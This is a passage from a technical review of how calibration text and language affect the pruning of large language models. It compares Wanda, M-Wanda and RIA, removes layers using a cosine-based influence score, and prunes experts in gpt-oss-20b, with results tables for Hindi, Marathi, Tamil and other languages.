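M-Wanda's gains over Wanda were consistent but modest. In Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity was 11.38 before pruning, 19.59 after Wanda and 18.57 after M-Wanda, so M-Wanda reversed about an eighth of the increase. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 56.6% to 57.8%. Perplexity also fell by 6% on 15 languages that were not in the calibration corpus, including Swahili, Zulu and Tamil. At 70% pruning, M-Wanda halved the perplexity, but both models were useless, with perplexities in the hundreds or thousands.

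An ablation by Choenni and Titov shows which change matters most. The table gives average perplexity over the 15 calibration languages.

| Model | Wanda | Wanda with different shares per layer | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.29 | 60.50 | 59.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.42 | 24.61 | 24.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.59 | 18.61 | 18.57 |

In the two larger models, the bonus for language differences and the activity factor together improved perplexity by only 0.04 to 0.05. Results for the 8B model varied by more than 0.2 between calibration samples. The bonus was meant to protect weights that serve only some languages, but there is no clear sign that it did. Either few such weights were at risk, or the variance of the inputs is a poor way to find them. Nearly all the gain came from pruning some layers less, which doesn't identify language-specific parts.

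They also found that RIA, a newer pruning method, slightly beat Wanda on English in Llama 3.1 8B (a perplexity of 25.05 against 25.16) but was worse on average over the 15 languages (20.45 against 19.59). Someone comparing the two only in English would therefore choose the wrong method for a multilingual model. The 8B model pruned to half its weights did no better on tasks than the intact 3B model, and the pruned 3B model did no better than the intact 1B one. At that level of pruning, using the smaller model may be simpler than pruning the larger one.

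The researchers drew random subsets of the 15 calibration languages and found that more varied subsets generally gave lower perplexity. A few subsets beat the full set, possibly because each language in them had more text, or by luck.

### Removing whole layers

A head lies between a weight and a layer in size. Removing a layer takes all its heads with it, so the choice of layers is closer to head pruning than the choice of single weights. Pandhare and Dhoka ranked layers by how much each changes the direction of the running vector:

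influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the vector before and after the layer

They removed the layers with the lowest influence, without retraining. In all three models, influence in the last third of the network (excluding the final layer) was 21% to 56% higher on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil than on English, and the difference was always larger there than in the middle layers. Measuring influence on English text therefore makes the late layers look more dispensable than they are for these languages.

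The layer rankings for English and the other languages nevertheless correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. Ma and colleagues reported almost the same range for heads in XLM-R and took it as evidence that the important heads are shared. Pandhare and Dhoka show that such a correlation doesn't guarantee safe pruning, because pruning depends only on the bottom of the ranking. When they removed two layers from Llama or Gemma, the pair chosen using English and the pair chosen using another language sometimes had only one layer in common.

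Changing just one of the layers removed can be enough to cause serious damage. When six of Qwen's 28 layers were removed based on English scores, the second-to-last layer was among them. Using scores for any of the Indian languages meant removing a middle layer instead. The table shows the average rise in perplexity on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil, with equal amounts of calibration text in both columns.

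| Model and layers removed | Chosen on English | Chosen on English, Hindi and Marathi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6 of 28 | 89% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2 of 26 | 51% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 of 26 | 79% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 of 26 | 242% | 133% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2 of 16 | 1,462% | 2,694% |

Balanced text helped a lot in Qwen and Gemma. The Llama figure is higher with balanced text because of Tamil, which the calibration text left out. But the influence score itself works badly in Llama. With two or four layers removed, both ways of choosing layers did worse than the average of ten random choices. A layer that barely changes the direction of the running vector can still be essential to later layers, and better calibration text doesn't fix that.

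The most useful lesson for heads is to check which ones fall below the cut-off in each language, as well as correlating the full rankings. The study can't show that heads are the reason the late layers matter for these languages, since each layer also contains a feed-forward network. Heads are a plausible part of the cause, though, because Gurgurov and colleagues found heads in the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B that carry the choice between Devanagari and Latin letters. All three Indian languages use non-Latin scripts, and the researchers note that without testing a language such as Spanish they can't tell whether the effect applies to non-English text in general.

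### Removing experts

Removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model leaves every attention head in place, because the experts are feed-forward networks. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the calibration text affects which experts are kept in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They recorded each layer's outputs on the calibration text, then searched for the set of experts that best reproduced those outputs with the rest switched off.

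They could remove about half the experts without falling below the original scores, and keeping about three quarters gave the best results. Calibrating on more than a small number of sequences brought no consistent gain. They report that English calibration still worked well on a knowledge test in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, as long as they removed only a moderate share of the experts. Performance fell faster with heavier pruning, and they suggest that the calibration language matters more when few experts remain.

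The evidence for this is thin. Salim and colleagues plot their results by language but don't give the numbers. They also describe one of their two calibration sets as language-specific in some places and English in others. If both sets were English, the study didn't compare English calibration with calibration in the test language, and it shows only that English calibration worked well enough.

They also compared broad calibration text with specialised text, using two tests, MathQA (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

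| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (not pruned) | 36.5% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40.8% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| C4 (English web text) | 38.9% | 61.7% | 50.3% |
| Private corpus (26 subject areas) | 40.5% | 61.1% | 50.8% |

Calibrating on mathematical text gave the best mathematics score, and calibrating on web text gave the best general score. The domain of the calibration text therefore seems to have a small effect, similar to what Puccioni and colleagues found when they calibrated on different programming languages. The gaps are only two or three points, the paper gives no error bars, and every pruned model scored higher than the original.

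Salim and colleagues treat the private corpus as a test of broad subject coverage, but it is also in Traditional Chinese. Both evaluations are in English, so calibrating on Chinese worked about as well for English as calibrating on English web text (C4). That may be better evidence for transfer between languages than their multilingual experiment, although the corpus also differs from C4 in quality and subject matter.
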